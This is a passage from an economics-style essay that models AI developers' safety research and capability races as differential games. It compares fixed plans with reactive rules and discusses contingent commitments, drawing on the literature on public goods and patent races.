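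In a steady state the developers replace exactly what goes out of date, so Nu = dS. One more unit of stock saves each developer q(T − S) a year. How much effort a developer makes depends on whose savings it counts and how long it expects them to last:

1. Under joint planning, the developers count everyone's savings. The extra unit fades at the rate d and they discount its later benefits at the rate r, so they set u = Nq(T − S)/(r + d).
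2. Under pre-committed plans, each developer counts only its own savings, so u = q(T − S)/(r + d).
3. Under linear reactive rules, each developer does k units a year less for every unit in the stock. The value of an extra unit then fades faster, because the other N − 1 developers ease off in response. This gives u = q(T − S)/(r + d + (N − 1)k).

To find k, let V(S) be a developer's total discounted cost from now on when the stock is S. Its best effort is −V′(S), the future cost that one more unit would save. In equilibrium, V must satisfy

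rV = (q/2)(T − S)² + u²/2 + V′(Nu − dS).

In words, the interest on the total cost equals this year's cost plus the change in future costs as the stock grows. If the rule is linear, V is quadratic, and matching the terms in S² gives (2N − 1)k² + (r + 2d)k = q. The steady states are then

- joint planning: S/T = N²q / (N²q + d(r + d))
- pre-committed plans: S/T = Nq / (Nq + d(r + d))
- linear reactive rules: S/T = Nq / (Nq + d(r + d + (N − 1)k)).

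With two developers and d = 0.2, r = 0.1, q = 0.08 and T = 1, the equation for k becomes 3k² + 0.5k = 0.08, so k = 0.1.

| Arrangement | Effort per developer, empty stock | Effort per developer, steady state | Steady-state stock | Total discounted cost per developer, from an empty stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint planning | 0.239 | 0.084 | 0.842 | 0.114 |
| Pre-committed plans | 0.153 | 0.073 | 0.727 | 0.124 |
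| Linear reactive rules | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0.667 | 0.133 |

*A Crash Course in Differential Games and Applications* (de Zeeuw, 2024) solves a pollution game for any number of countries, which provides a check on the steady states. Safety effort corresponds to how far a country cuts emissions below the level it would choose if pollution did no harm, and the safety stock corresponds to the pollution those cuts prevent. With the numbers above, de Zeeuw's formulas give pollution levels of 15.8, 27.3 and 33.3 percent of the uncontrolled level, which are exactly the shortfalls from T in the table.

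If neither developer did anything, each would bear a cost of 0.4. Reactive rules achieve 93 percent of the saving that joint planning would, so the developers themselves lose little by not planning jointly. But the outcome is much worse for someone who cares only about the safety shortfall, which is twice as large as under joint planning. Most of that difference arises because developers ignore each other's savings, which they also do under fixed plans. In this example, pooling the research would raise the stock by almost three times as much as fixing both budgets in advance.

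### Why reacting lowers effort

At the reactive steady state, one more unit of knowledge saves a developer about 0.027 a year at first. If its rival's effort were fixed, the unit would be worth 0.089 in total. But each developer knows that its rival will cut its effort by a tenth of a unit a year for every extra unit in the stock, which lowers the value to 0.067. The rival cuts its effort because, as in the two-quarter game, it has less to gain from more safety once the stock is higher.

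This result comes from Fershtman and Nitzan's *Dynamic voluntary provision of public goods* (1991). They studied people who contribute to a public good over an infinite period, and found that free riding gets worse when contributions depend on the observed total. Without commitment, a contributor can free ride on everyone's future contributions as well as their current ones. Fershtman and Nitzan compared fixed plans with a *linear* reactive rule and assumed quadratic costs of contributing, as Dockner and Nishimura point out in *Private Investment of a Public Project?*, and both assumptions matter to the result.

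### When the benefit doesn't level off

Suppose each unit of safety knowledge is worth the same regardless of how much already exists, say 0.03 a year to each developer. An extra unit from developer 1 then gives developer 2 no reason to contribute less. Each developer contributes 0.03/(0.1 + 0.2) = 0.1 a year whatever the stock, so the usual reactive equilibrium is the same as the one in fixed plans. The stock settles at 1. Joint planners would contribute twice as much and reach a stock of 2, so free riding remains even though reacting no longer makes it worse.

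Reactive strategies help if knowledge becomes more valuable as it accumulates. For example, a good method for reading a model's internal states may be worth little until someone else works out how to act on the readings. Suppose a stock S is worth 0.01S + S²/150 a year to each developer. Efforts are then strategic complements, and in the linear reactive equilibrium each developer puts in 1/30 of a unit more effort per year for each unit in the stock. The stock settles at 0.75 under reactive rules, compared with 0.6 under fixed plans.

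How demand changes with income can also reverse the ranking. In *Privately provided public goods in a dynamic economy*, Marsiliani and Renstroem (2010) let contributors accumulate wealth. If people want more of both the public good and private consumption as they get richer, fixed plans provide more of the public good in the long run. If they want less private consumption as they get richer, reactive rules provide more. The second assumption seems odd for people and even odder for companies, but the result shows that the ranking depends on preferences as well as the information structure.

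A more worrying case is a field that needs a critical mass. De Zeeuw describes a game in which farmers' fertiliser runs into a lake. Past a certain level of inflow, the lake flips into a polluted state, and it doesn't recover until the inflow falls well below that level. If the lake starts dirty enough, users who follow fixed plans can be trapped in the polluted state. With the best reactive rules, they can escape and end up close to the joint optimum, although the cleanup is expensive. But if the lake starts clean enough for fixed plans to keep it clean, the best reactive equilibrium may be worse than those plans. Safety research could have a similar threshold if small teams lose people and knowledge faster than they can replace them.

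### Reactive rules that encourage effort

Even with diminishing returns, the linear rule may not be the best reactive equilibrium, because more efficient non-linear ones may exist (*An integral transformation approach to differential games*, 2025).

The key quantity is the slope m of a developer's rule at the steady state, meaning how much its effort changes for each extra unit of stock. The stock then settles at

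S/T = Nq / (Nq + d(r + d − (N − 1)m)).

In the example, the linear rule has a slope of −0.1 and leads to 0.667. A slope of zero leads to 0.727, as under fixed plans, and a slope of +0.1 leads to 0.8. A slope above +0.1 won't work for developers who are building the stock up. For each extra unit of stock, the two would together add more than the 0.2 units that go out of date, so the stock would move away from the steady state instead of settling there.

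A developer does more when the stock is higher, even though one more unit is then worth less, because its rival follows the same kind of rule. If developer 1 slacks and the stock falls, developer 2 will slack too, so developer 1 loses some of its rival's effort along with its own. Each developer therefore loses more by slacking, and is willing to maintain a higher stock, than it would if the other's effort were fixed. Neither has to remember who slacked, since both look only at the stock.

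Dockner and Long showed in *International Pollution Control* (a 1991 working paper, published as an article in 1993) that when two countries share a stock of pollution, reactive rules can support a long-run stock as low as the joint optimum as the discount rate approaches zero. The same is true in the safety example, where at r = 0 the best steady state that such rules can reach from below equals the joint optimum of 0.889.

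With r = 0.1, the limit is 0.8 instead of 0.842. To find the whole rule that leads there, differentiate the equation for V. Wherever a symmetric equilibrium rule u(S) is smooth and effort is positive, it must satisfy

u′ · [(2N − 1)u − dS] = (r + d)u − q(T − S).

Solving this backwards from a stock of 0.8 gives a rule with three parts:

- Starting from an empty stock, each developer puts in 0.135 units a year and eases off as the stock grows, until effort reaches 0.076 at a stock of 0.72.
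- Each developer then raises its effort slightly, to 0.080 at a stock of 0.8.
- If the stock ever exceeds 0.8, each developer cuts its effort to about 0.027, and the excess goes out of date.

This rule leads to a higher steady-state stock than fixed plans do, but each developer's total cost is 0.127, compared with 0.124 under the plans. The reactive developers build the stock slowly and take about twelve years to catch up with the committed ones. Anyone who expects the dangerous years to come soon should therefore prefer the plans.

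### Rules with a cliff

The third part of that rule contains a jump, and jumps allow much better outcomes in some games. Jaakkola and Wagener find all the symmetric reactive equilibria with finitely many jumps in a climate model of the same form as the pollution game. Their five players represent major powers with a discount rate of 1.5 percent a year. The atmosphere starts with 0.5 trillion tonnes of carbon from past emissions, and under full cooperation this would rise to 1 trillion.

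Under the linear rule, the stock settles at 3.7 trillion tonnes. The best smooth rule is hardly better: with the same parameters, the stock would settle at about 3.5 trillion. In the best equilibrium with jumps, the countries emit more than under the linear rule until the stock reaches 0.61 trillion tonnes, which takes 13 years. Then they all cut their emissions at once to the level that nature absorbs.

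After that, the threat of a much higher stock deters each country from emitting a little more. If the stock rose above the threshold, every country would start to emit more, and the stock would drift towards that higher level. The threat works like a punishment for breaking a promise, except that the level of the stock triggers it. It is credible because each country's emissions remain a best reply to the others' even during the drift.

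The linear equilibrium achieves a little more than half of the benefit that full cooperation would bring over ignoring climate damage, while the best equilibria achieve 80 to 100 percent. Jaakkola and Wagener also prove that the linear rule is the worst of all the symmetric equilibria in which a country's payoff changes continuously with the stock.

These percentages don't carry over to safety research, because the two problems have opposite starting points. The climate game starts with a fairly clean atmosphere that the countries have to avoid spoiling. Safety research starts with little knowledge, which corresponds to an atmosphere already full of carbon. Jaakkola and Wagener's conditions give less encouraging results for the two-developer example. From an empty stock, the best symmetric reactive equilibrium ends at 0.8 and closes only 30 percent of the cost gap between the linear rule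 and joint planning, while fixed plans close 49 percent.

A rule with a cliff could *hold* the stock at the joint optimum of 0.842 if the developers somehow got there first. If the stock then fell slightly below that level, both developers would do slightly less than needed to restore it, and it would slide to 0.76. Fear of this slide keeps them both working, but any accident that lowered the stock, such as the departure of a good team, would start the slide even if neither had slacked. Jaakkola and Wagener conjecture that their equilibria survive very small random shocks, but safety research is likely to suffer large ones.

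The contrast between plans and rules is even sharper when contribution costs are linear. In Dockner and Nishimura's model, every unit costs a contributor the same, and no contributor benefits enough from a unit to justify providing it alone. Nobody contributes under fixed plans, but a suitable reactive rule leads everyone to contribute and makes the efficient stock a steady state. Each contributor gives more when the stock is higher, by just enough to make the others indifferent about how much they give.

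That result has limits. When the discount rate is positive, the efficient steady state is unstable under this rule, because a stock slightly below it falls further. Contributors who start from a lower stock end up at a lower steady state. Someone who is indifferent between contributing and not has no strict reason to contribute.

### Which rule would developers choose?

Even if good reactive rules exist, Dockner and Long say that developers certainly could not simply be left to react. Their model assumes two identical countries with complete information and no randomness. Even then, the countries reach the good outcome only if they choose matching rules from an infinite set of equilibria. Their smooth rules also work only from certain starting stocks. Rowat (2007), in *Non-linear strategies in a linear quadratic differential game*, requires a rule to specify what happens from every stock,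 and finds that a continuum of non-linear equilibria exists only under a further condition. The good equilibria that Jaakkola and Wagener construct also cover every stock, by including jumps.

Suppose developer 1 follows the rule that should lead to 0.8 while developer 2 follows the linear one. The stock settles at only 0.70, and developer 1 puts in 20 percent more effort than its rival. Developer 1's more ambitious rule makes the world a little safer, but developer 1 would do better by switching to a best reply. A developer unsure which rule its rivals follow therefore has a good reason to choose the simple linear rule.

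Talks among AI developers could help them build a shared stock of safety. Jaakkola and Wagener suggest that climate negotiations are partly a way to choose among equilibria, so countries may gain more by agreeing on a good set of rules than by bargaining over shares. Such an agreement needs no outside enforcement once everyone expects the others to follow it. AI developers might agree, for example, to raise safety spending when a common measure of progress rises and lower it when the measure falls.

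This rule would be hard to defend in public. When the measure fell, safety would be worse than before, and every developer would have to spend less on it. They would all be tempted to meet again and agree to ignore the drop, and if they expected to do that, the threat would no longer deter them. Jaakkola and Wagener acknowledge this problem. In all their equilibria, there are some stocks at which the players would prefer to renegotiate and start afresh if they could. Some equilibria are also traps, in which every country pollutes heavily because none can reverse the rise in pollution alone.

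### More developers

Cohen and Jian, who showed that the gap between plans and rules can vanish as players are added, also bounded its size. Let ε measure how far the players' costs depart from those of a benchmark game in which plans and rules lead to the same behaviour. For N players, the mean-square difference between the two equilibria is at most a constant times N³ε². If ε shrinks in proportion to 1/N², this bound shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

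But their players each have a separate state, whereas AI developers all add to one stock of safety. With a common stock, the answer depends on whether the additional developers are newcomers, each as large and as exposed to disaster as the first two, or come from splitting the same industry into smaller developers, with total stakes and total research costs unchanged. Joint planners would reach 0.842 however finely the industry was split.

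| Number of developers | Newcomers: fixed plans | Newcomers: linear rules | Split industry: fixed plans | Split industry: linear rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.727 | 0.667 | 0.727 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.800 | 0.718 | 0.640 | 0.574 |
| 5 | 0.870 | 0.775 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| 10 | 0.930 | 0.837 | 0.348 | 0.315 |
| 50 | 0.985 | 0.927 | 0.096 | 0.093 |

As newcomers join, the gap in the stock first widens, to nearly 0.1 at five developers, and then slowly closes. Reacting looks worse when judged by the safety shortfall, which is 1.2 times as large under linear rules as under fixed plans with two developers, and about five times as large with fifty. Each developer cuts its effort only slightly when the stock grows, but these cuts add up when there are many developers.

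When the industry splits into many small developers, the gap between the reactive and pre-committed equilibria almost disappears, because each developer gains so little from its own safety research that it does almost none in either case. A small gap therefore doesn't show that the outcome is safe. The gap is considerable with three to ten developers, the number that might plausibly matter at the frontier.

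Marsiliani and Renstroem find a similar difference in their economy. If people want more of the public good as they get richer, a larger population provides more of it under fixed plans, but not necessarily under reactive rules.

The gap also depends on how far the players' interests conflict. *More Information is Not Always Better* (Gupta, Allen and colleagues, 2025) studies zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. It shows that, for a broad class of two-player zero-sum games, an equilibrium path under reactive rules also meets the basic conditions for one under fixed plans, and vice versa. A rival in such a game already chooses the action that hurts you most, so a small change in its action has no first-order effect on you, and you gain nothing by steering its response. Two developers that cared only about their relative position would therefore have little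 reason to prefer plans to rules, but a common interest in safety makes a rival's response worth influencing.

### What kind of stock is safety research?

One reason to treat safety efforts as substitutes is that safety research has diminishing returns. In Gan's illustrative calibration, the first year of safety research removes 64 percent of the original danger, the second 23 percent and the third 8 percent. If one developer publishes the first year's results, its rival has much less to gain from another year of work. Developers can also easily move researchers and computers from safety to products, so the rival could quickly take advantage of the published work.

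However, returns may hardly diminish over the range that developers will cover. Suppose the target is ten times as far away and q is a tenth as large, so that the first unit of research is worth the same as before. Two developers with fixed plans then cover only 21 percent of the distance to the target, and reactive developers end up with a stock 4 percent smaller, compared with 8 percent smaller in the original example. The further developers are from solving the problem, the less difference reacting makes.

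There are also good reasons to expect complements. Researchers build on one another's tools, and a field with more people in it can support shared test sets, conferences and training. A safer rival also makes a developer's own safety work more worthwhile, at least for work that the rival can't simply copy. Suppose a developer can remove a 10 percent chance that its own systems cause a catastrophe. If its rival has a 50 percent chance of causing one, doing so raises the chance that both survive by only 5 percentage points. If the rival's chance is 10 percent, the gain is 9 points.

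One developer's safety research can substitute for its rivals' research or complement it, depending on the kind of research. Fixing a known weakness is probably a substitute, since rivals don't need to repeat the work once the solution is public. Basic research is more likely to be a complement, especially early on, when one discovery makes others possible. Securing a developer's own data centre adds nothing to a common stock, but a disaster elsewhere could still make that security pointless. A developer that wants its rivals to do more may therefore do better to publish tools and open questions than finished fixes, even if the fixes would make everyone safer at first.

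One could test whether developers' safety efforts are substitutes or complements by watching what rivals do after a developer publishes a safety method that clearly works. If they cut the teams working on the same problem and don't move those researchers to other safety work, efforts are substitutes. If they hire people to extend the method, efforts are complements. Safety budgets that rise and fall together are not enough to show that efforts are complements. All developers may spend more in the same year because a new model frightened them, even if each would have spent less had the others done more.

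## When the safety problem turns out harder or easier than expected

The developers in the last two sections knew how large their pool was, or how much safety knowledge would be enough. Real developers know neither, but they learn as they go. A trusted method may fail on the next generation of models, or an old worry may turn out to have an easy fix. A developer that follows a fixed plan can't act on what it learns. This is the main argument for reacting, and it would apply even to a developer with no rivals.

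### News about rivals and news about safety

*On the Foundations of Dynamic Games and Probability* (2025) calls information endogenous if the players' own decisions produce it, and exogenous if the players only receive it. A rival's safety budget is endogenous. Whether a certain kind of model can hide its intentions from a certain kind of test is exogenous, at least once the model exists.

In the earlier games, reacting to information that developers could influence led them to hold back on safety work or overdraw the pool. Reacting to a discovery that neither developer can influence doesn't create that incentive. A developer could therefore commit to a level of safety spending that doesn't depend on its rivals but does respond to new findings about safety. For example, it could promise to spend 10 percent of its compute on safety whatever its competitors spend, and 20 percent if an outside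 institute finds that current monitoring methods fail on new models.

Many signals mix information about how hard the safety problem is with information about how much work rivals are doing. If shared safety knowledge grows more slowly than expected, the problem may be harder than people thought, or a rival may have done too little.

### How wrong must the plan be?

This calculation is original and extends the previous section's stock model, in which two developers build towards a known target of 1. Suppose the target is instead 1 + e or 1 − e with equal chance, and both developers learn which just after the time for fixing plans. The calculation compares each developer's average yearly loss in the steady state, which is the cost of its effort plus the harm from the remaining safety shortfall.

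Developers with fixed plans aim at the average target, so the stock settles at 0.727 as before. Each loses

0.00562 + 0.04e².

The second term arises because harm grows with the square of the shortfall. A target that is further away than expected therefore increases harm more than a target that is nearer by the same amount reduces it.

Under the linear reactive rule, each developer's effort is 0.133 times the target minus 0.1 times the stock. Effort and stock both grow in proportion to the target, and the average loss is

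0.00667(1 + e²).

Reacting does better than pre-committing once e exceeds about 0.18. This threshold is low, since few people would claim to know within 18 percent how much safety research is enough.

The developers have a third option, which is to fix two schedules in advance, one for each target, and follow whichever applies. With e = 0.25, the results are:

| Arrangement | Stock if the target is 0.75 | Stock if the target is 1.25 | Average yearly loss per developer |
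|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed plan | 0.727 | 0.727 | 0.0081 |
| Linear reactive rule | 0.500 | 0.833 | 0.0071 |
| A fixed plan for each target | 0.545 | 0.909 | 0.0060 |

The pair of plans has a 16 percent lower loss than the reactive rule for every value of e. It uses the news about the target, but neither developer can get the other to do more by doing less itself. Like any fixed plan, it doesn't adjust to contingencies that nobody thought to list.

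The break-even of 0.18 leaves out the years in which developers build up the stock. If they start from an empty stock and those years are counted, the break-even rises to 0.19, or to 0.24 if the news takes five years to arrive. The formula for the fixed plan holds only up to e = 0.27, because beyond that the plan overshoots the easier target. In the model, both developers see the news at the same time and believe it.

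Which strategy is better also depends on how much one worries about the harder case. Someone worried mainly about that case should prefer reactive developers once e exceeds 0.09, because they then end up closer to the harder target. But averaged over both cases, the fixed plan leaves a smaller shortfall, 0.273 compared with 0.333.

### A plan built for bad news

Another way to deal with uncertainty is to fix a plan that is good enough even if the safety problem turns out harder than expected. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works out such a plan in a model of a single lab with no rivals. A regulator sets the rules without knowing the productivity of safety research, meaning how much a month of research reduces the danger.

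The scenario runs from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that dominates top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. The regulator makes two promises:

- The ceiling: the hazard rate will never exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies.
- The deadline: no capability milestone will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed.

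Gan measures productivity relative to a value fitted to the AI Futures Project's judgments. At that value, as in the last section, a year of ordinary safety research removes 64 percent of the danger.

Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would create a hazard 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve that hazard almost six times. At the fitted productivity, this takes about 17 months even if all compute goes to safety research, and the lab has 30 months in total. If productivity is below 0.57 of the fitted value, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any rule, even one that reacts to news.

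Gan's solution is called learn-then-replay:

1. For 12 months, the lab puts all its compute into safety research and doesn't advance capability.
2. By then, its compute has quadrupled. The lab can now repeat the full-speed development path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and it reaches every milestone exactly a year late.
3. The lab puts the other seven eighths into safety research until development ends in month 30.

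This is a fixed plan, and it keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan leaves the question open. At 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed with the fitted productivity. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of five years of services.

Better evidence reduces the loss that the promises cause. A regulator that could rule out any productivity below the fitted value could let the lab learn for only 7.5 months, and customers would lose 4.1 percent. Such evidence is therefore valuable even to someone who intends to commit to a plan, provided that it arrives before they commit.

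Learning first works well only if early knowledge still protects later models. If half of that knowledge loses its value as capability rises, the plan needs safety research to be slightly more productive than the fitted value. If stronger models also make safety research three times as productive, the best time to start a year-long pause moves from the beginning to month 9. But waiting is risky under a ceiling, because a late pause can't undo an earlier breach.

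### Fixed dates or fixed danger

A risk ceiling is a reactive rule. In Gan's simulations, the lab slows down when the hazard reaches the limit and moves the freed compute into safety research. A lab can instead fix its shares of compute, for example at 7.7 percent for capability research and 25 percent for safety. It then reaches each milestone on the same date however productive safety research is, and only the danger varies. Under a ceiling, the delay grows as safety research becomes less productive, for example from 12 months at the fitted productivity to 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter.

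When safety research is less productive than expected, the ceiling can be more dangerous than full speed. It raises the probability of catastrophe by 6.6 percentage points at half the fitted productivity and by 20.1 points at a quarter. The lab keeps running dangerous models while it waits for protection that comes very slowly, and even a low hazard adds up over enough months. The fixed shares *lower* the probability by 15.3 points at a quarter of the fitted productivity, but raise it by 5.4 points if safety research achieves nothing.

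These figures depend on the choice of baseline. Gan rescales the hazards so that full speed always carries a 75 percent risk. If the hazards stay as they were, halving productivity raises the full-speed risk to 93.5 percent, and the ceiling lowers it to 88.1 percent. The ceiling then causes almost 33 months of delay, so the deadline fails under either baseline. Reacting to news about safety helps only if the response suits the news, and slowing down is a poor response to learning that extra time adds little protection.

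### When a planner would spend, and what news would change

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks when a single planner, again with no rivals, should spend compute on safety. The planner minimises the chance of catastrophe, but customers may lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months.

If the planner takes the extra compute from customers and keeps the safety share constant, it can devote 14.8 percent of compute to safety, and the risk falls from 75 percent to 57.7 percent. If it uses the same safety budget early, the risk falls to 51.0 percent. The best twelve-stage schedule gives safety research more than a third of compute at the start and 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to its endpoint. Starting early helps because the knowledge gained protects against nearly all the danger still to come.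 Customers also lose less when the lab takes compute from them early, while its models are weaker and it has less compute to serve them with. The balance would shift toward safety, rather than toward customers, only if safety research became more than three times as productive over the period.

For 13 possible technologies, Gan also tests how much the planner loses by choosing constant shares before it knows how safety research works. In the ten where safety work doesn't also advance capability, the fixed choice comes within 0.28 percentage points of an informed planner's best constant shares. In the other three, where it does, the planner can lose up to 5.9 points at the 11.5 percent budget. Safety work that speeds up development takes less away from customers, so an informed planner would do more of it.

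News is worth little here because Gan's planner maximizes safety within a fixed budget and can't spend more when the news is bad. If productivity is only a quarter of the fitted value and customers can use all the compute that a finished lab frees, the planner's chosen shares leave a 96.75 percent chance of catastrophe, and an informed planner with the same budget could not lower it by choosing different constant shares. News mattered much more in the stock model, where developers weigh danger against cost and so do more when the problem is harder. A promise to spend a fixed amount on safety therefore gives up most of the value of learning that the amount is too small.

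Both of Gan's papers use a 12-month limit on delay in place of a rival, so they don't show whether a real rival would slow down or speed up after seeing a lab stop for a year. Gan models competing labs separately.

### Commitments that name their evidence

A contingent commitment states in advance what evidence will change a developer's conduct, and how. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a commitment of this kind that a regulator could impose on a firm. In its model, people learn about a technology by developing it, which is risky because they can't undo it, and by waiting, which is slow. Restraint now lets them stop later if the news is bad.

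Their solution is an adaptive speed limit, which changes with what people learn. It is robust to different ways the firm might learn and different preferences it might have. They also prove that it is the only such mechanism that is time-consistent. They leave open where the limits should be, who should decide, and how to monitor and enforce them.

When there are several developers, it is better to tie a promise about safety work to a fact that no developer's effort can change, such as whether a named monitoring method detects deception in a named class of models. Suppose developer 1 instead promises to do more safety work whenever the total measured danger rises. If developer 2 slacks, the danger rises and developer 1 has to make up for it, so the promise becomes a reactive rule again, with the same free riding.

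Developers also shouldn't supply the evidence themselves. In the example with e = 0.25, suppose the target is actually 0.75, but developer 1 convinces developer 2 that it is 1.25. Developer 2 follows its plan for the harder case, developer 1 eases off, and developer 1's yearly loss falls from 0.0032 to 0.0012. Each developer therefore has a reason to exaggerate the problem to its rivals, and to understate it to a regulator that would respond to bad news by slowing that developer down.

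Contingent commitments can be easier to verify than fully reactive rules. *First-Order Algorithms for Constrained Nonlinear Dynamic Games* (2020) points out that players in a feedback equilibrium must be able to measure the state at every step. A contingent commitment requires only the evidence specified in it, perhaps a single test on a fixed date, and a way to check that the developer then keeps its promise.

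The second check may be the harder one. A ceiling requires outside assessors to estimate the hazard, and as Gan notes, nobody has measured the productivity of safety research in those terms. Compute shares that change at a capability milestone are more practical, but auditors would have to tell safety research from capability research, and labs don't yet keep the records needed to do that. According to Gan's paper on frontier compute, Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool, and its estimate that safety received about 6 percent of research compute relies on best-effort labels for one week.

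A contingent commitment must also specify what happens if the evidence is late or disputed. If the developer may continue as before, it gains by delaying a test it expects to fail. Requiring it to slow down until the result is in gives it a strong incentive to get the test done, but also to pressure the testers for a quick pass.

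## A capability race with a common risk of disaster

In the earlier games, developers mostly chose how much to draw from a pool or how much safety research to do. Developers also choose how fast to make their systems more capable, and one that moves too fast endangers its rivals as well as itself. Economists have studied races between firms, mostly for patents, for more than half a century, and had to decide early on whether to model the firms as following plans or rules.

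### Races for a patent

Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, modelled several firms that look for the same invention. Each can adjust its research to the date and to how much every firm has learned so far. In equilibrium, however, research depends on the date alone. A firm's chance of success in the next instant depends only on its current effort, so past research, its own or a rival's, gives it no reason to change course. Fixed plans and reactive rules therefore lead to the same race. (Fudenberg and Koh describe Reinganum's firms as committing to open-loop strategies. The firms behave as if they had, but Reinganum doesn't assume it.)

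Plans and rules lead to different outcomes once past research affects the chance of discovery. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983), by Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, that chance grows with a firm's experience, and one firm can profitably do research but two can't. If the firms respond to each other's progress and the one behind can never overtake, it gives up at once, however small the lead. If the firms could instead commit themselves to plans, the one behind could commit to staying in, and the leader's best reply would be to leave.

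Later models disagree about what a firm does when it falls behind. Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. In their later *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the leader works harder than the follower, and both work harder as the gap closes. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage race. But in Doraszelski's *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (2003), knowledge from past research keeps adding to the chance of discovery. The follower eventually works harder than the leader, which can rely more on what it already knows. The evidence is also mixed. In a laboratory test of Harris and Vickers's 1987 model, also titled *Racing with uncertainty*, leaders did not invest more than followers who were fairly close behind.

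Whether the firm behind tries to catch up matters even more in an AI race, because the prospect of this can deter the other firm from speeding up.

### Adding a common danger

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms are in a race with no finish line. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability, A, is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do.

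The frontier is the higher of the two firms' capabilities. A disaster cannot happen while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above the threshold, both firms face the same hazard rate, which never falls as the frontier moves further above it. A firm that pauses above the threshold remains dangerous until safety catches up, because the risk comes from the models it already has. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

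Until then, firm i earns profits at the rate exp(aA_i − bA_j), where A_j is its rival's capability and a > b > 0. Its profits rise with its own capability at the rate a and fall with its rival's at the rate b. Both firms discount the future at a rate r > a − b, so even an endless race has a finite value.

Take g = 0.5, a = 0.10, b = 0.06 and r = 0.08, with time in years and a constant hazard of 0.03 above the threshold. (This example and its numbers are original, though they use Fudenberg and Koh's formulas.) One unit of capability is then a year of full-speed work. Suppose the firms start level, exactly on the threshold, and measure payoffs in years of current profit:

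- If both pace, their profits grow by g(a − b), or 2 percent a year, without any danger. This is worth 1/(r − g(a − b)) = 1/0.06 = 16.7.
- If both race, their profits grow by 4 percent a year, but the hazard acts like extra discounting. This is worth 1/(r − (a − b) + 0.03) = 1/0.07 = 14.3.

Both firms would therefore prefer to slow down together. But one firm can't bring this about by slowing down alone, since its payoff also depends on how its rival responds.

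### When firms race and when they pace

Fudenberg and Koh mostly study two sets of reactive rules. Under the racing profile, both firms race in every state. Under the pacing profile, what a firm does depends on its position:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
- Firms that are level race if they are below the threshold and pace if they are on it. If they are above it, they pause until safety catches up, unless that would take too long to be worthwhile.
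- A firm that is ahead does whatever is best for it, given that its rival is racing to catch up.

The hazard may rise during a race, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard. For example, suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises by 0.01 for each unit the frontier is above the threshold. Racing firms then face a hazard of 0.05 after ten years. With the other numbers as before, the effective hazard is 0.044.

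Two cutoffs for the effective hazard divide the possibilities into three regions:

1. Below (1 − g)(a − b), which is 0.02 in the example, the racing profile is a Markov perfect equilibrium. No Markov perfect equilibrium has firms that start level on the threshold pacing forever.
2. Between 0.02 and (1 − g)a, which is 0.05, both profiles are equilibria.
3. Above 0.05, the pacing profile is an equilibrium and the racing profile isn't.

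The lower cutoff comes from comparing joint racing with joint pacing. When both firms race, their profits grow faster by (1 − g)(a − b), but they take on the hazard. A firm that starts level and races earns at least the value of joint racing whatever its rival does, because the rival can't go faster than the first firm. So if joint racing is worth more than joint pacing, neither firm will settle for pacing.

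The upper cutoff comes from the case of a leader whose rival is racing behind it. Only the leader's capability determines the danger, so the leader can remove the danger by slowing down to g, giving up (1 − g)a in growth. If the hazard is higher than this loss, the leader prefers to slow down at least until its rival catches up, so racing is no longer the best reply in every state.

Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, because pacing firms then give up less growth. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.008 and 0.02, and at a hazard of 0.03 only the pacing profile remains an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh prove that a higher hazard also favours pacing, as does greater patience when the hazard rises during the race. However, if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing remains an equilibrium when the rate of increase is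 small enough, even if safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

### Starting too late

The pacing profile leads to pacing only from some starting points. Suppose the firms in the example are level but already above the threshold. They will wait for safety to catch up only if they are less than 1.7 units above it, a wait of up to 3.4 years. If they are further above it, they would lose too much growth by pausing and would still be exposed to disaster while they waited. So they race forever, even though they would have paced if they had started on the threshold.

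A large lead can also keep a developer racing, because a leader on the threshold has to let its rival catch up, and lose its extra profits, before the two can pace side by side. In the example, the leader will do this if its lead is less than 3.1 units, but will race forever if its lead is larger. If the hazard is above 0.05, a leader on the threshold slows down however far ahead it is.

If the hazard is constant, a leader above the threshold either waits immediately or never waits. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard rises with distance, the leader may race a little longer and then pause. A firm that is still accelerating may therefore be following the pacing profile, so outsiders would find it hard to tell the two profiles apart.

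### The same race with fixed plans

To compare plans with rules, suppose the firms again start level on the threshold but now follow fixed plans. This comparison is original.

If plans are pre-committed and one firm races instead of pacing, its rival still paces as planned. The first firm's profits then grow by a − gb, or 7 percent a year, so racing is worth 1/(r − a + gb + 0.03) = 1/0.04 = 25. Pacing is worth only 16.7, so it isn't an open-loop equilibrium. Under the pacing profile, by contrast, the rival would race as soon as it fell behind, and the first firm would get only 14.3.

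With a constant hazard h, pacing therefore survives a switch to racing forever if

- h ≥ (1 − g)(a − b) when the rival gives chase
- h ≥ (1 − g)a when the rival's path is fixed.

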